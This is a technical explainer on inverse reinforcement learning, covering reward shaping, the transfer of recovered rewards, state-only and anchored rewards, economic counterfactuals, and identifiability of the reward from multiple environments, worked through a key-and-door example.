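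So the simplest equivalent reward isn't necessarily the true one. Jenner and Gleave recommend using several measures of simplicity and showing people all the results. In the key example, someone who saw all three rewards in the table would at least know they have to decide whether the expert wants the treasure, wants to open the door or just dislikes wasting time.

The search is more reliable as a test for errors other than shaping. Jenner and Gleave applied it to rewards that AIRL had learned from demonstrations in the same kind of grid. No potential brought these rewards close to the true one. Since the search had worked well when shaping was the only problem, much of the remaining difference was probably real error. AIRL did not return a shaped version of the true reward here, although in theory it should.

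Rewards learned from comparisons of behaviour were also noisy, though the search often helped. In one experiment with a simulated car that has to climb a hill, Jenner and Gleave shaped the true reward with the optimal values before generating the comparisons, to imitate people who give credit for progress. The search made the learned reward much simpler, which suggests that it removed much of this credit.

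### Unlocking the door

Reading the recovered reward's values can reveal a problem, but a test is needed to see whether the problem affects an agent's behavior. The simplest test is to train an agent from scratch on the recovered reward in the original environment. This exposes the mistake of using Q* or V* as a reward, because the agent picks up the key and keeps it.

Gleave and colleagues point out that such trials can mislead in both directions. An agent may fail with the right reward because the training algorithm failed, or it may succeed with a wrong reward. For example, suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward prefers A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A while A is available, but otherwise goes to C, the worst option.

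To test for instrumental value, we should therefore change the environment so that the means no longer leads to the end or is no longer necessary. In the key example, we can unlock the door, so that trying it from S leads straight to the treasure, or remove the key, so that reaching for it achieves nothing. The table shows the true return from S for an agent that plans perfectly with each recovered reward and γ = 0.9.

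| Recovered reward | Original environment | Door unlocked | Door unlocked, key removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| A*, computed from the actual next state | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| A*, stored as a table of states and actions | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Shaping with 0, 5, 5, 0, stored as a table of states and actions | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Reward fitted with γ′ = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.5 per step that starts with the key in hand | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |

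With A* stored as a table, the agent still fetches the key when the door is unlocked. If the key is removed, the table still gives 0 for reaching for it, so the agent keeps reaching forever and never gets the treasure. With the second shaped reward, the agent collects 4.5 for every failed attempt.

The last row shows that a reward can pass all three trials and still assign value to the key itself. We can detect a small bonus like this by making the treasure harder to get. If we add a seven-step corridor between the door and the treasure, keeping the key forever is worth 5 under this reward, but going for the treasure is worth only 4.8. The agent stays outside, while an agent with the true reward would still walk down the corridor. It therefore makes sense to vary the distance to the goal as well as the usefulness of the means.

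### Where the next state comes from

The second and third rows of the table use the same advantage, but only one of them survives the change. In the second row, we compute the reward for each step as:

r(s, a) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

Here V* is the value function from the original environment and s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. Going through the unlocked door gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 8.1 = 0.9, so the agent takes the short cut. In the third row, the table gives −0.81 for the same action. That number is 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1, which was right when the door was locked and the agent stayed in S. The reward for the action still includes the value of that old next state.

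Potential-based shaping computed from the actual next state leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics with the same discount factor, because the potentials still cancel along every path. Fu and colleagues warn that a shaped reward may no longer produce the right behavior when the dynamics change, but their example is a reward that depends only on the state and action.

They illustrate the problem with three states, S, A and B, and no discounting. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both then lead back to S. The true reward is 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. An equivalent reward instead gives 1 for action a and −1 for action b. If someone swaps the two actions, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent following this equivalent reward keeps choosing a and gets a true reward of −1 every time it returns. If its reward had been 1 for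 entering A and −1 for entering B, the agent would have switched to b.

Fu and colleagues also state a theorem that a reward must depend only on the state to give the right policies under all dynamics. This is too strong, because a reward with shaping that depends on the next state also gives the right policies. Their proof works only for rewards that don't depend on the next state.

The next state can also enter the reward through a learned model of the environment. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces Φ(s′) with its average over the next states the model predicts. This can help when transitions are random. On a simulated walking robot with random disturbances and 10 demonstrations, the method scored 2,509 and AIRL scored 1,171, although the method also used the model to generate extra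 training data. If the environment changes, someone has to update the model inside the reward, or the reward will still average over next states predicted for the old environment.

Even when the reward depends on the next state, shaping cancels only under the discount factor it was built for. With potentials of 0, 20, 20 and 0, an agent that plans with a discount factor below 0.8 prefers losing 2 per step forever to losing 10 in the treasure room, so it keeps the key, whereas it would open the door under the true reward.

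An approximate fit can also spoil the cancellation, especially if the potentials are large. With potentials of 0, 200, 200 and 0, waiting in K has a reward of −20 a step and is worth −200 in total, while opening the door is worth −191. If a neural network outputs −19 instead, an error of 5%, waiting forever is worth −190 and the agent never opens the door. Learned rewards always contain some error, so it is safer to remove large potentials even when they are harmless in theory.

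### Transfer experiments with AIRL

Fu and colleagues ran some of the best-known trials of this kind. In random 16-state environments, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward was restricted to depend only on the state. They also ran two larger trials with simulated bodies.

In the first, a point had to move around a wall to reach a goal. The gap was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and for the test Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. They trained a new policy on each recovered reward in the changed environment. For comparison, they transferred a policy that GAIL had learned in the original environment. Each score is the average of five runs, and higher is better.

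| What Fu and colleagues transferred | Maze with moved gap | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-path reward, states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Whole-path reward, states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

When the AIRL reward could depend on actions, it led the new policy towards the old path through the maze, which was now blocked. The state-only reward transferred much better because it couldn't reward an action for the state it used to lead to. In the maze, it did almost as well as the true reward. In the ant task, the ant trained on the state-only reward learned to turn around and crawl with its back legs, but it scored only 41% as much as one trained on the true reward.

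Whole-path rewards failed to transfer even in their state-only form. They had also done badly in the original ant environment, so we can learn little about transfer from their failure. To interpret a failed transfer, we need to know how well the reward worked in the original environment.

*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reran both tests with similar results. State-only AIRL scored −8.87 in the maze and 111.7 with the disabled ant. A variant that gives different weights to different states raised the ant's score to 298.1. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also used a disabled ant and a maze with a moved gap. They object that rewards for walking usually include a penalty for large movements, which a state-only reward can't express. Their method lets the reward depend on actions, and they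 report that it transfers better than earlier methods.

Gleave and colleagues got worse results when they tested AIRL in the same maze task by training new agents from scratch on its rewards. With the state-only reward, the new agents scored −27.3 in the original maze and −22.7 in the changed one, compared with −5.19 and −6.59 for the true reward. Yet the policy that AIRL had trained alongside the reward scored −5.43 in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable for the steps this policy took but wrong for the steps a new agent tries while learning. Since the reward failed even before the wall moved, instrumental value tied to the old maze wasn't the only problem.

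Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, had similar trouble. Their version of AIRL did poorly on four simulated robots even after a lot of tuning. On the one robot where they retrained an agent from scratch with AIRL's reward, the agent scored slightly below zero, while their own method matched the expert. They also list a score of 130.3 for AIRL on the disabled ant, but this probably isn't a replication. The scores for AIRL and the true reward are identical to Fu and colleagues' scores, and the score for GAIL matches the one from Fu and colleagues' maze.

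The result also seems to depend on how the ant's body is changed. *oIRL* (2020) tested AIRL on two other altered ants. The ant with one shortened leg scored 134.3 with AIRL's reward and 335.4 with the true reward. The "big" ant scored −11.6 with AIRL's reward and 142.9 with the true reward. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) couldn't retrain a disabled ant using a reward from its own version of AIRL. The paper suggests that the particular leg sizes in Fu and colleagues' test may have made relearning easier.

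The disagreement may come partly from the algorithm that trains the policy. Fu and colleagues used TRPO, while Ni and colleagues used SAC, a newer algorithm that reuses old experience to learn from fewer trials. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that rewards transferred poorly when SAC trained the policy inside AIRL. They transferred better when PPO, a successor to TRPO, trained that policy and SAC trained only the new agent in the changed environment. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the same combination. A method can therefore fail a transfer test with one training algorithm even if it would have produced a usable reward with another.

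## Restricting the form of the reward

Demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert leave one number per state (the potential) undetermined. Assuming that the reward has a certain form can determine these numbers, because most potentials produce a reward that doesn't have that form. People usually assume either that the reward depends only on the state or that they already know the reward of one action.

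### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues built the state-only assumption into AIRL. An unrestricted discriminator learns the soft advantage, so they split its function f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the current state, and h acts as a potential. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV_soft(s′) − V_soft(s). This has the same form as f, so g can match the reward and h can match the soft value. After training, we keep g and discard h.

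In the key example, the log-probability that the expert tries the locked door in S is −1.42. An unrestricted f stores that number as a penalty on trying the door. With f split into g and h, g(S) can be 0 and h(S) can be the soft value of S, about 14.2. The penalty then comes entirely from h, because 0 + 0.9 × 14.2 − 14.2 = −1.42.

This shows that the split can separate the reward from the value, but g might still absorb some of the value. Fu and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which it can't. For dynamics without chance, the proof takes four steps:

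1. Any two rewards that fit the same soft-optimal expert differ by a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
2. If both rewards depend only on the state, this difference can't change with the action. Φ(s) is the same for every action, so Φ(s′) must be too. All the states that the agent can reach in one step from s therefore have the same potential.
3. Call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state (or from one of the two). Linked states share a potential. If x is linked to y and y to z, all three share it.
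4. If such chains connect every state to every other, Φ is a constant c. The two rewards then differ by (γ − 1)c, which is the same for every step.

Fu and colleagues call the requirement in the last step "decomposability". When it holds, at the optimum AIRL's g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the soft value plus a constant.

Some ordinary environments fail the requirement. Suppose an agent on a chessboard must move one square up, down or sideways at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no black square is linked to a white one. With γ = 0.9, we can add 10 to the reward of every black square and −9 to that of every white square without changing any of the agent's choices. If a later version of the agent can stand still, it will stop on a black square and collect 10 a step. Letting the original expert stand still would have linked the two colours.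 Fu and colleagues mention self-transitions of this kind as one way to meet the condition.

### The key can no longer earn a reward of its own

From S, the agent can go to K or stay in S, so S and K are linked. From K, it can go to T or stay in K, so K and T are linked. S, K and T therefore share a potential, so the rewards in S and K must be equal. This means a state-only reward that fits the soft-optimal expert can't be higher for having the key than for not having it.

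But T leads only to End, and End only to itself, so End isn't linked to any other state. The expert never chooses between End and another state, so we can't tell from its choices how End compares with the others. If we set the reward of End to 0, one number p is still free. The reward is p in S and K and 10 + 10p in T.

| Reward | S | K | T | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (true reward) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
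| p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| p = −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards in all three rows predict the expert's choices exactly. In the last row, the treasure has a reward of 0, and the expert hurries through the door only because every step outside the treasure room has a reward of −1. If someone unlocks the door, an agent with this reward still goes straight in. But if someone adds an exit from S to End, leaving at once gives a return of −1, while fetching the key and entering the treasure room gives −1.9, so the agent leaves without the treasure.

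We can remove the last free number with one more fact, such as that standing outside is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. We could also let the expert stay in the treasure room for another step, which would link T to End.

Ni and colleagues' f-IRL also learns a state-only reward, but without a separate network for h. It trains a soft-optimal agent on the current reward and compares how often the agent and the expert visit each state. It then raises the reward along paths through states that the expert visits more often than the agent, and repeats. The method needs the expert's states but not the actions, and a designer can also specify the desired visit frequencies by hand. Ni and colleagues say that it recovers the true reward up to a constant, but their argument builds on Fu and colleagues' theorem, so f-IRL also needs linked states. It would leave p free in the key example.

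### Sparse rewards and the perfect expert

The proof assumes a soft-optimal expert. If the expert never errs, a state-only reward can still favour the key, because any bonus between −9 and 1 for each step that starts in K keeps the expert's behaviour optimal.

Ng and Russell also used state-only rewards. Their first algorithm maximises the difference in value between the expert's action and the next-best one, summed over states, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. The penalty favours sparse rewards. They suggested using the largest λ that doesn't make every reward zero.

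In the key example, the separation between the two actions is V(K) − V(S) in S and V(T) − V(K) in K, leaving out a common factor of γ. The sum is V(T) − V(S). With the reward of End set to 0, this equals:

0.19 R(T) − R(S) − 0.9 R(K)

A unit of reward in the treasure room adds only 0.19 to the separation, while a unit of penalty in S adds 1. With λ just below 1, the algorithm therefore assigns a penalty to S and zero reward to every other state. Under this reward, the expert dislikes being without the key but has no reason to open the door. The algorithm rewards the treasure room only if λ is below 0.19.

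So a preference for sparse rewards can favour the means over the end. It works better as a tie-breaker among the state-only rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert. Among the rewards in the table above, and all others with the same formula, only the true one is non-zero in just one state. Sparsity must still be measured by counting non-zero values, because minimising the sum of absolute values would select p = −1, which has a sum of 2, compared with 10 for the true reward.

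### When the reward depends on the action

The obvious objection to state-only rewards is that people care about what they do as well as the states they reach. Actions take effort and cost money, and some ways of doing something are ruder or more dangerous than others.

Suppose the true reward includes a penalty of 5 for the effort of picking up the key. A state-only reward can still fit the soft-optimal expert perfectly, with 0.56 for each step in S, 0 in K and 10 in T. It represents the effort of picking up the key as a reward for not having it. Then suppose someone unlocks the door but puts a six-step corridor behind it. Walking in requires no key and no effort, so an agent with the true reward goes for the treasure. An agent with the state-only reward stays in S, because waiting there forever has a value of 5.56 and walking in has a value of only 5.34.

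Other violations are easier to see. If the expert can open the door gently or kick it open, and both lead to the same state, a state-only model must predict that the expert does each equally often. A strong preference for the gentle way would show that the model is wrong.

Fu and colleagues' benchmark results are consistent with the objection. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could depend only on the state. On a swimming robot, the scores were almost equal, at 139 and 136. One possible reason for the HalfCheetah gap is that the robot's true reward includes a penalty for large movements, but the state-only version may also have trained badly.

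One reply is to include the relevant traces of an action in the state, such as a dent in the door or the energy left in a battery. Another is to let the reward be a state reward minus an action penalty, where each action has its own penalty, which is the same in every state. This form is still restrictive enough to be useful. In the treasure room both actions lead to End, so if the expert prefers one of them there, the difference must be effort. Once we have learned each action's penalty in T, we can correct for it in S and K, and the argument about linked states still holds.

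### When the dynamics involve chance

The second step of the proof can fail when transitions are random. A state-only reward then requires only that the average potential of the next states be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues state their general theorem without excluding random transitions, but their proof assumes that all possible next states have the same potential, which doesn't follow. If every action leads to a random state, all the states are linked, but an observer can't learn anything about a state-only reward from the agent's choices.

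In a less extreme case, the agent in S has an even chance of finding the key whatever it does. A reward of 0 in S, 1 in K and 20 in T then fits the soft-optimal expert as well as the true reward does. Having the key again earns a reward, because the expert can never choose between K and S.

AIRL's split can also fail when transitions are random. If the door sticks half the time, an agent in K that tries it may stay in K, just as it would if it reached for the key again. Both steps then have the same f, because f depends only on the two states. But at the optimum f must equal the log-probability of the action, and the expert tries the door more often than it reaches for the key, so no choice of g and h makes f correct for both actions. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, which is noisy, and their theorem about g and h assumes deterministic dynamics.

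The averaged potential that Zhan and colleagues use avoids the conflict:

f(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Here f depends on the action through the learned dynamics P̂. On two Atari games with built-in randomness and 10 demonstrations each, the method scored 323 and 14,400, compared with 148 and 1,200 for a version of AIRL that processes images. The experts scored about 446 and 22,300.

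However, R can depend on the action here, so it can absorb any potential that h leaves out. The theorem that Zhan and colleagues prove about their shaping term says that it preserves the optimal policy, not that R is the true reward. They also bound how far an error in the learned dynamics can move the reward. For every reward that fits under the true dynamics, another fits under the learned dynamics and differs from it by at most:

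γ/(1 − γ) × number of states × model error × largest reward

With γ = 0.9, four states, a model error of 0.01 and a largest reward of 10, the limit is 3.6. This limit compares the two sets of fitting rewards and doesn't determine which reward in the set the method will return. The experiments in the main text test imitation in the original environment. To recover a state-only reward when transitions are random, it would make sense to keep the averaged h and restrict R to the state.

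### Anchors

If the reward has to depend on actions, we can instead fix the reward of one action in every state. Economists have long done this in dynamic discrete choice, their counterpart of IRL, where the fixed action is usually doing nothing. If we know the reward of this anchor action, a₀, we can rearrange the earlier formula for the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert to:

V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′)

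V is the only unknown in this equation. This is the Bellman equation of a world in which a₀ is the only action, so it has exactly one solution. Substituting V into the earlier formula gives the reward of every other action.

Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, turned this into a method for neural networks. They first estimate the expert's policy, which can be done with unrestricted AIRL, then solve the one-action problem for the Q-values, and finally subtract the discounted value of the next state. They prove that this recovers the true reward, even with stochastic dynamics, if the anchor is correct and the policy and dynamics are known exactly. In their simulations the method recovered the reward more accurately than state-only AIRL, maximum entropy IRL and a linear model. But the simulated reward satisfied the anchor, as their method assumes, and depended on actions, which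 state-only AIRL rules out.

As an example of an anchor, suppose the agent in the key example can also leave, which takes it from S, K or T to End and earns nothing. Then V(s) is −log π(leave | s) plus 0.9 times the value of End, so the less often the expert leaves a state, the higher that state's value. The soft-optimal expert leaves about once in 2,900 visits to S, once in 10,300 visits to K and once in 44,000 visits to T. We can work out the values from these three rates, and then the true reward, including the 0 for picking up the key.

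These rates are also hard to measure. If the observer by chance sees twice as many departures from K as expected, the estimate of V(K) falls by log 2, or 0.69. The recovered reward for picking up the key then rises from 0 to 0.62. Geng and colleagues note that very small probabilities make the logarithm explode, and they suggest capping them. In their error bound, an error in the log-probabilities can grow by a factor of 2/(1 − γ) in the recovered reward, which is 20 when γ = 0.9. A good anchor is therefore an action that the expert takes fairly often.

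An anchor must also be true in every state, including those where the end is found. Our earlier assumption that reaching for the key always earns 0 moved the treasure's reward to opening the door. A popular alternative, which singles out no action, is to make the rewards in each state average zero over the actions. In the key example, this rule can reward only the means. It gives 0.67 for picking up the key, 0.82 for opening the door and 0 for the treasure. The treasure gets 0 because both actions in the treasure room are equally good, so their rewards can average zero only if both are zero.

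### What false anchors do to economic predictions

Economists use recovered rewards to predict the effects of policies, so they have studied false anchors closely. Their standard case is a firm that decides each year whether to be active in a market. The firm pays an entry cost when it starts and a fixed cost in each active year, and it gets a resale value for its land or equipment when it leaves. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013) show in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* that we can't determine these three amounts separately from records of entry and exit, even if we know the firm's revenue and running costs. Most of the studies they list set the resale value to zero, and some set the fixed cost to zero instead.

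The table applies their formulas to a firm with an entry cost of 10, a fixed cost of 1, a resale value of 8 and γ = 0.95. All four columns fit the firm's behaviour equally well.

| | True | Resale value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 | Entry cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 10 | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Fixed cost per year | 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Resale value | 8 | 0 | 28 | −2 |
| Value of a 20% cut in the entry cost | 2 | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

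Setting the resale value to zero is the same as shaping the true reward with a potential of 8 for owning the premises. This adds 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 to the reward for entering and subtracts 8 from the reward for leaving. The premises correspond to the key. The firm values them partly for their later resale value, and the false anchor moves that value into the reward for buying them.

Some predictions do not depend on which column is used. Suppose the government pays every new entrant 2. Adding 2 to the reward for entering leaves each column a shaped version of the true reward, so all four columns predict the same response. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki prove that this holds for any change that adds a known amount to the firm's profits. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, add that predictions of behaviour are also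 unaffected by the choice of reward when a policy removes one of the options.

A subsidy of 20% of the entry cost is different, because any error in the entry cost also makes the size of the subsidy wrong. With the fixed cost set to 0, the subsidy lowers the entry cost from 30 to 24. The firm can then enter and leave a year later with 28, which is worth 26.6 at the time of entry. Since this is more than the 24 it paid, the firm can profit by repeating the cycle. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated market, where setting the fixed cost to 0 exaggerated the subsidy's effect on turnover and welfare. With the resale value set to 0 instead, their predictions could even go in the wrong direction.

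Predictions about new dynamics can also fail, which matters most for transfer. In a simulation by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, firms must own land, whose price averages 10. At that price, the true entry cost is 16.5, the resale value is 10.5 and the fixed cost is 0.4. Setting the resale value to zero gives estimates of 6.0 for the entry cost and 0.93 for the fixed cost. They then lowered the average land price to 9. At any given current price, firms should become less likely to enter, because they can expect cheaper land if they wait. The model estimated with a resale value of zero instead predicted that the chance of entry at a price of 10 would rise from 5.3% to 7.3%.

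The estimated fixed cost contains a forecast of the land's resale value under the old prices, and the estimate stays the same when prices change. In the same way, a stored advantage still penalizes a door after someone has unlocked it. If only something unrelated to the resale value changed, such as demand, the false anchor would do no harm.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested an anchor on real data. An earlier study of American farmland had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. The team added farmland sale prices, which they treated as measurements of V, and rejected the zeros. The original and corrected models predicted the same land-use response to a lasting change in crop returns. But their predictions differed, even in direction, for a policy that makes replanting more expensive, such as a fertiliser tax. The correction relies on its own assumptions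 about the land market. Still, where people trade the means, its price gives direct evidence of its value, which choices alone can't provide.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that a model can predict behaviour correctly and still get the effect on welfare wrong. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) recounts a result that predictions about known additive changes can also fail when several firms respond to one another. The survey suggests computing a range of predictions instead of relying on a single anchor. In the example above, an analyst who knows only that the resale value lies between 6 and 9 could still say that the 20% cut is worth between 1.6 and 2.2.

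### Using an anchored reward in a new environment

Even with a true anchor, the recovered reward contains estimation error, and planning in a new environment can make that error worse. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this step in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They fix the average reward in each state under a chosen mix of actions, which covers both single-action anchors and the zero-average rule. The usual procedure estimates the reward in the original environment and then plans with it in the new one as if it were exact, so any error left in the first fit carries directly into the new reward.

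Hao and colleagues instead solve for both environments together. Their joint equations correct the new environment's Bellman equation for the mismatch left in the original environment's, so that small errors of this kind cancel. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment remain.

They tested both procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments, using "no treatment" as the anchor. The new environment differed from the original in its dynamics, its discount factor and the amount of randomness in the policy. With 2,500 recorded episodes from the original environment and 25,000 from the new one, the joint method cut the mean squared error in the state values from 83.4 to 6.7. It barely improved the resulting policy, whose shortfall from the best policy fell from 0.171 to 0.168. The joint method is therefore much more useful for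 predicting how well a patient is likely to do than for choosing a treatment.

A third method, which corrects the two-step solution, shows how much the recovered reward depends on accuracy at the anchor action, "no treatment". It matched the joint method's policy and had almost the same average error in the quantity from which both compute the reward. But its error in that quantity for "no treatment" was four times as large. Because the reward of every other treatment is a difference from "no treatment", this error spread to all of them, and the squared error of the recovered reward was 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the joint method.

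Hao and colleagues take the anchor as given, so neither procedure can correct a false one. It is easy to choose a false anchor in medicine. If "no treatment" earned zero in every state, leaving a patient alone would earn the same reward whether the patient was healthy or dying. Any credit for good health would then have to go to the treatments that lead to it.

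## Observing the expert under several conditions

We can observe the same expert under different conditions instead of restricting the form of the reward. If a driver stops visiting petrol stations after buying an electric car, we have good evidence that the earlier visits were only a means of getting fuel, which we could not have learned from any number of trips in the old car.

This works because, when a reward is a table over states and actions, its shaping term depends on where each action leads under the original dynamics. If an action starts leading somewhere else, the same table usually stops being a shaped version of the true reward. A reward that explains a soft-optimal expert's behavior in both environments must therefore differ from the true one by a term that is shaping under both sets of dynamics.

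Cao and colleagues turned this into a condition on pairs of decision problems that share their states, actions and reward but may differ in dynamics, discount factor or both. Suppose Φ₁ and Φ₂ are potentials that produce the same shaping term in the two problems:

Φ₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) Φ₁(s′) = Φ₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) Φ₂(s′), for every s and a

If this forces at least one of the potentials to be constant, they call the pair "value-distinguishing", and they prove that the two policies together then determine the reward up to a constant. With n states and k actions, there are n × k equations for 2n unknown potential values, so two actions are just enough in principle. With more actions, more of the equations can be redundant.

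### Eliminating potentials in the key example

Suppose we know that End has a reward of 0, so its potential is 0 too. If we observe the soft-optimal expert with the door locked, Φ(S), Φ(K) and Φ(T) can still take any value.

Now we unlock the door and watch again. Trying the door from S used to lead back to S and now leads to T. Nothing else has changed, so the potentials must be the same in both environments, and the table's entry for trying the door in S must satisfy:

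0.9Φ(S) − Φ(S) = 0.9Φ(T) − Φ(S)

This gives Φ(S) = Φ(T), which rules out the earlier shaped reward with potentials of 0, 5, 5 and 0. Under that reward, the expert would fetch the key 96% of the time even when the door is open, but it does so 21% of the time.

But the expert's behavior still doesn't determine Φ(K). With potentials of 0, 5, 0 and 0, the reward is 4.5 for picking up the key, −0.5 for waiting with it, −5 for opening the door and 10 for the treasure. This reward fits the expert's behavior perfectly in both environments. Unlocking the door makes the key unnecessary, but the expert can still pick it up and use it as before, so the 4.5 and the −5 still cancel after discounting.

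To settle the question of the key, we lock the door again and take the key away. Reaching for the key and trying the door now both leave the agent in S. The true reward is 0 for both actions, so the expert chooses each half the time. Under the reward above, the expert would reach for the missing key 99% of the time. To match the expert's behavior, a recovered reward must be the same for both actions in S, which requires Φ(K) = Φ(S).

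| Environments in which we watch the expert | Condition on the potential | Free numbers | A false reward that still fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked | None | 3 | 4.5 for picking up the key, −0.5 per step from K, 5 for the treasure |
| Door locked; door unlocked | Φ(S) = Φ(T) | 2 | 4.5 for picking up the key, −0.5 for waiting with it, −5 for opening the door, 10 for the treasure |
| Door locked; door locked and no key | Φ(S) = Φ(K) | 2 | 4.5 for opening the door, 5 for the treasure |
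| All three | Φ(S) = Φ(K) = Φ(T) | 1 | −1 for every step outside, 0 for the treasure |
| Door locked; door unlocked and no key | Φ(K) = 1.1Φ(S) − 0.1Φ(T) | 2 | 4.5 for picking up the key, −0.5 for waiting with it, −50 for opening the door, 60 for the treasure |

Observing the expert in the three environments still leaves one constant in the reward undetermined, the same one that remained when we assumed a state-only reward. The expert may therefore still just want to get away from the outside.

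Observing the expert in a new environment constrains the potential only at states that the changed transitions led to before or lead to now. If we change where one action in a state leads and leave at least one other action there unchanged, the old and new next states must have the same potential. Changing where trying the door leads shows that S and T have the same potential, and changing where reaching for the key leads shows the same for K and S. The three states then share one unknown constant. We could remove it by making trying the door from S end the task, since S and End would then have to have the same potential.

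The last row of the table shows why making one change at a time can be better. If we unlock the door and remove the key together, both actions in S lead somewhere new, so the potential of S can differ between the two environments. This extra freedom uses up one of the two new equations, and the key can still have a reward of its own.

### The rank test

Cao and colleagues' condition is impractical to check by hand in a larger world, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) restated it as a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the matrices of transition probabilities under action a in the first and second environments, and I is the identity matrix. The calculation uses a larger matrix, which has I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side for each action, with the results for all actions stacked. With |S| states,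 two soft-optimal experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this larger matrix, its number of linearly independent rows, is 2|S| − 1.

In the key example, the test requires a rank of 7 with two environments. The locked and unlocked doors give only 5, because they don't determine the reward for the key or how End compares with the other states. Adding the missing key as a third environment raises the rank to 10, but the test then requires 3|S| − 1 = 11.

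Most pairs of environments that differ in every state meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray also met the condition. In the key example, by contrast, each change affects a single state.

Changing the expert's discount factor instead of the environment can also reveal the reward. For two experts with the same dynamics but different discount factors, Rolland and colleagues' test requires the differences between the actions' transition matrices to have a combined rank of |S| − 1. The same condition lets a single expert reveal a state-only reward, so the key example fails it here too.

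The remaining ambiguity is worse here than for state-only rewards. If one expert uses γ = 0.9 and another uses γ = 0.5, a reward of −0.5 for each step outside, 4 for opening the door and 0 for the treasure fits both exactly. Observing both experts shows that getting the key has no special reward, but the treasure's reward can still be wrongly assigned to opening the door, which is only a means to it. A third expert with γ = 0.8 would expose the error, because opening the door now rather than one step later is worth 1.6 more under the true reward but only 1.3 more under the false one.

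Rolland and colleagues prove that observing an expert under two discount factors is enough to predict its behaviour under any third, if some action can swap places with every other action without changing the result. Order matters in the example with the key, because the agent gets in only if it reaches for the key before trying the door. In every case, the observer has to know the discount factors.

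### When the reward stays ambiguous but still transfers

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments we observe the expert in. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing experts can't determine the reward if part of the state changes independently of their actions. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every step on a rainy day doesn't change the expert's choices, because the expert can't affect the weather. We therefore can't learn from those choices whether the expert likes rain.

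This is harmless as long as the agent can't control the weather in the new environment either. Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether the rewards that fit two experts will also produce the right policy in a third environment. The rewards will transfer if watching an expert there would not constrain them further. For example, rewards recovered with the door locked and unlocked will also work for a door that opens half the time, because the only condition is again Φ(S) = Φ(T). They may fail if the key is missing.

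Rolland and colleagues tried the test on a grid with wind, where the state included one of four wind directions. Watching four experts with different mixtures of winds didn't reveal the true reward, and further experts added nothing, but the four were enough to train an optimal agent for any other mixture. In a standard economic model of a firm that invests under random changes in productivity, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, but rewards learned from two experts at mild levels of randomness still worked at a much higher level. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, such as sales and capital, the two experts were enough to determine it exactly.

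### Nearly identical environments

The rank test gives a yes or no answer, but observers have a limited number of demonstrations. Suppose that instead of unlocking the door, we loosen the lock so that trying the door from S succeeds 1% of the time. This imposes the same condition, Φ(S) = Φ(T), and gives the same rank. But the expert now reaches for the key 75.3% of the time, and the shaped reward with potentials of 0, 5, 5 and 0 predicts 76.3%. We would need several thousand visits to S to notice the difference. With the door fully unlocked, the two figures are 21% and 96%, so a handful of visits is enough.

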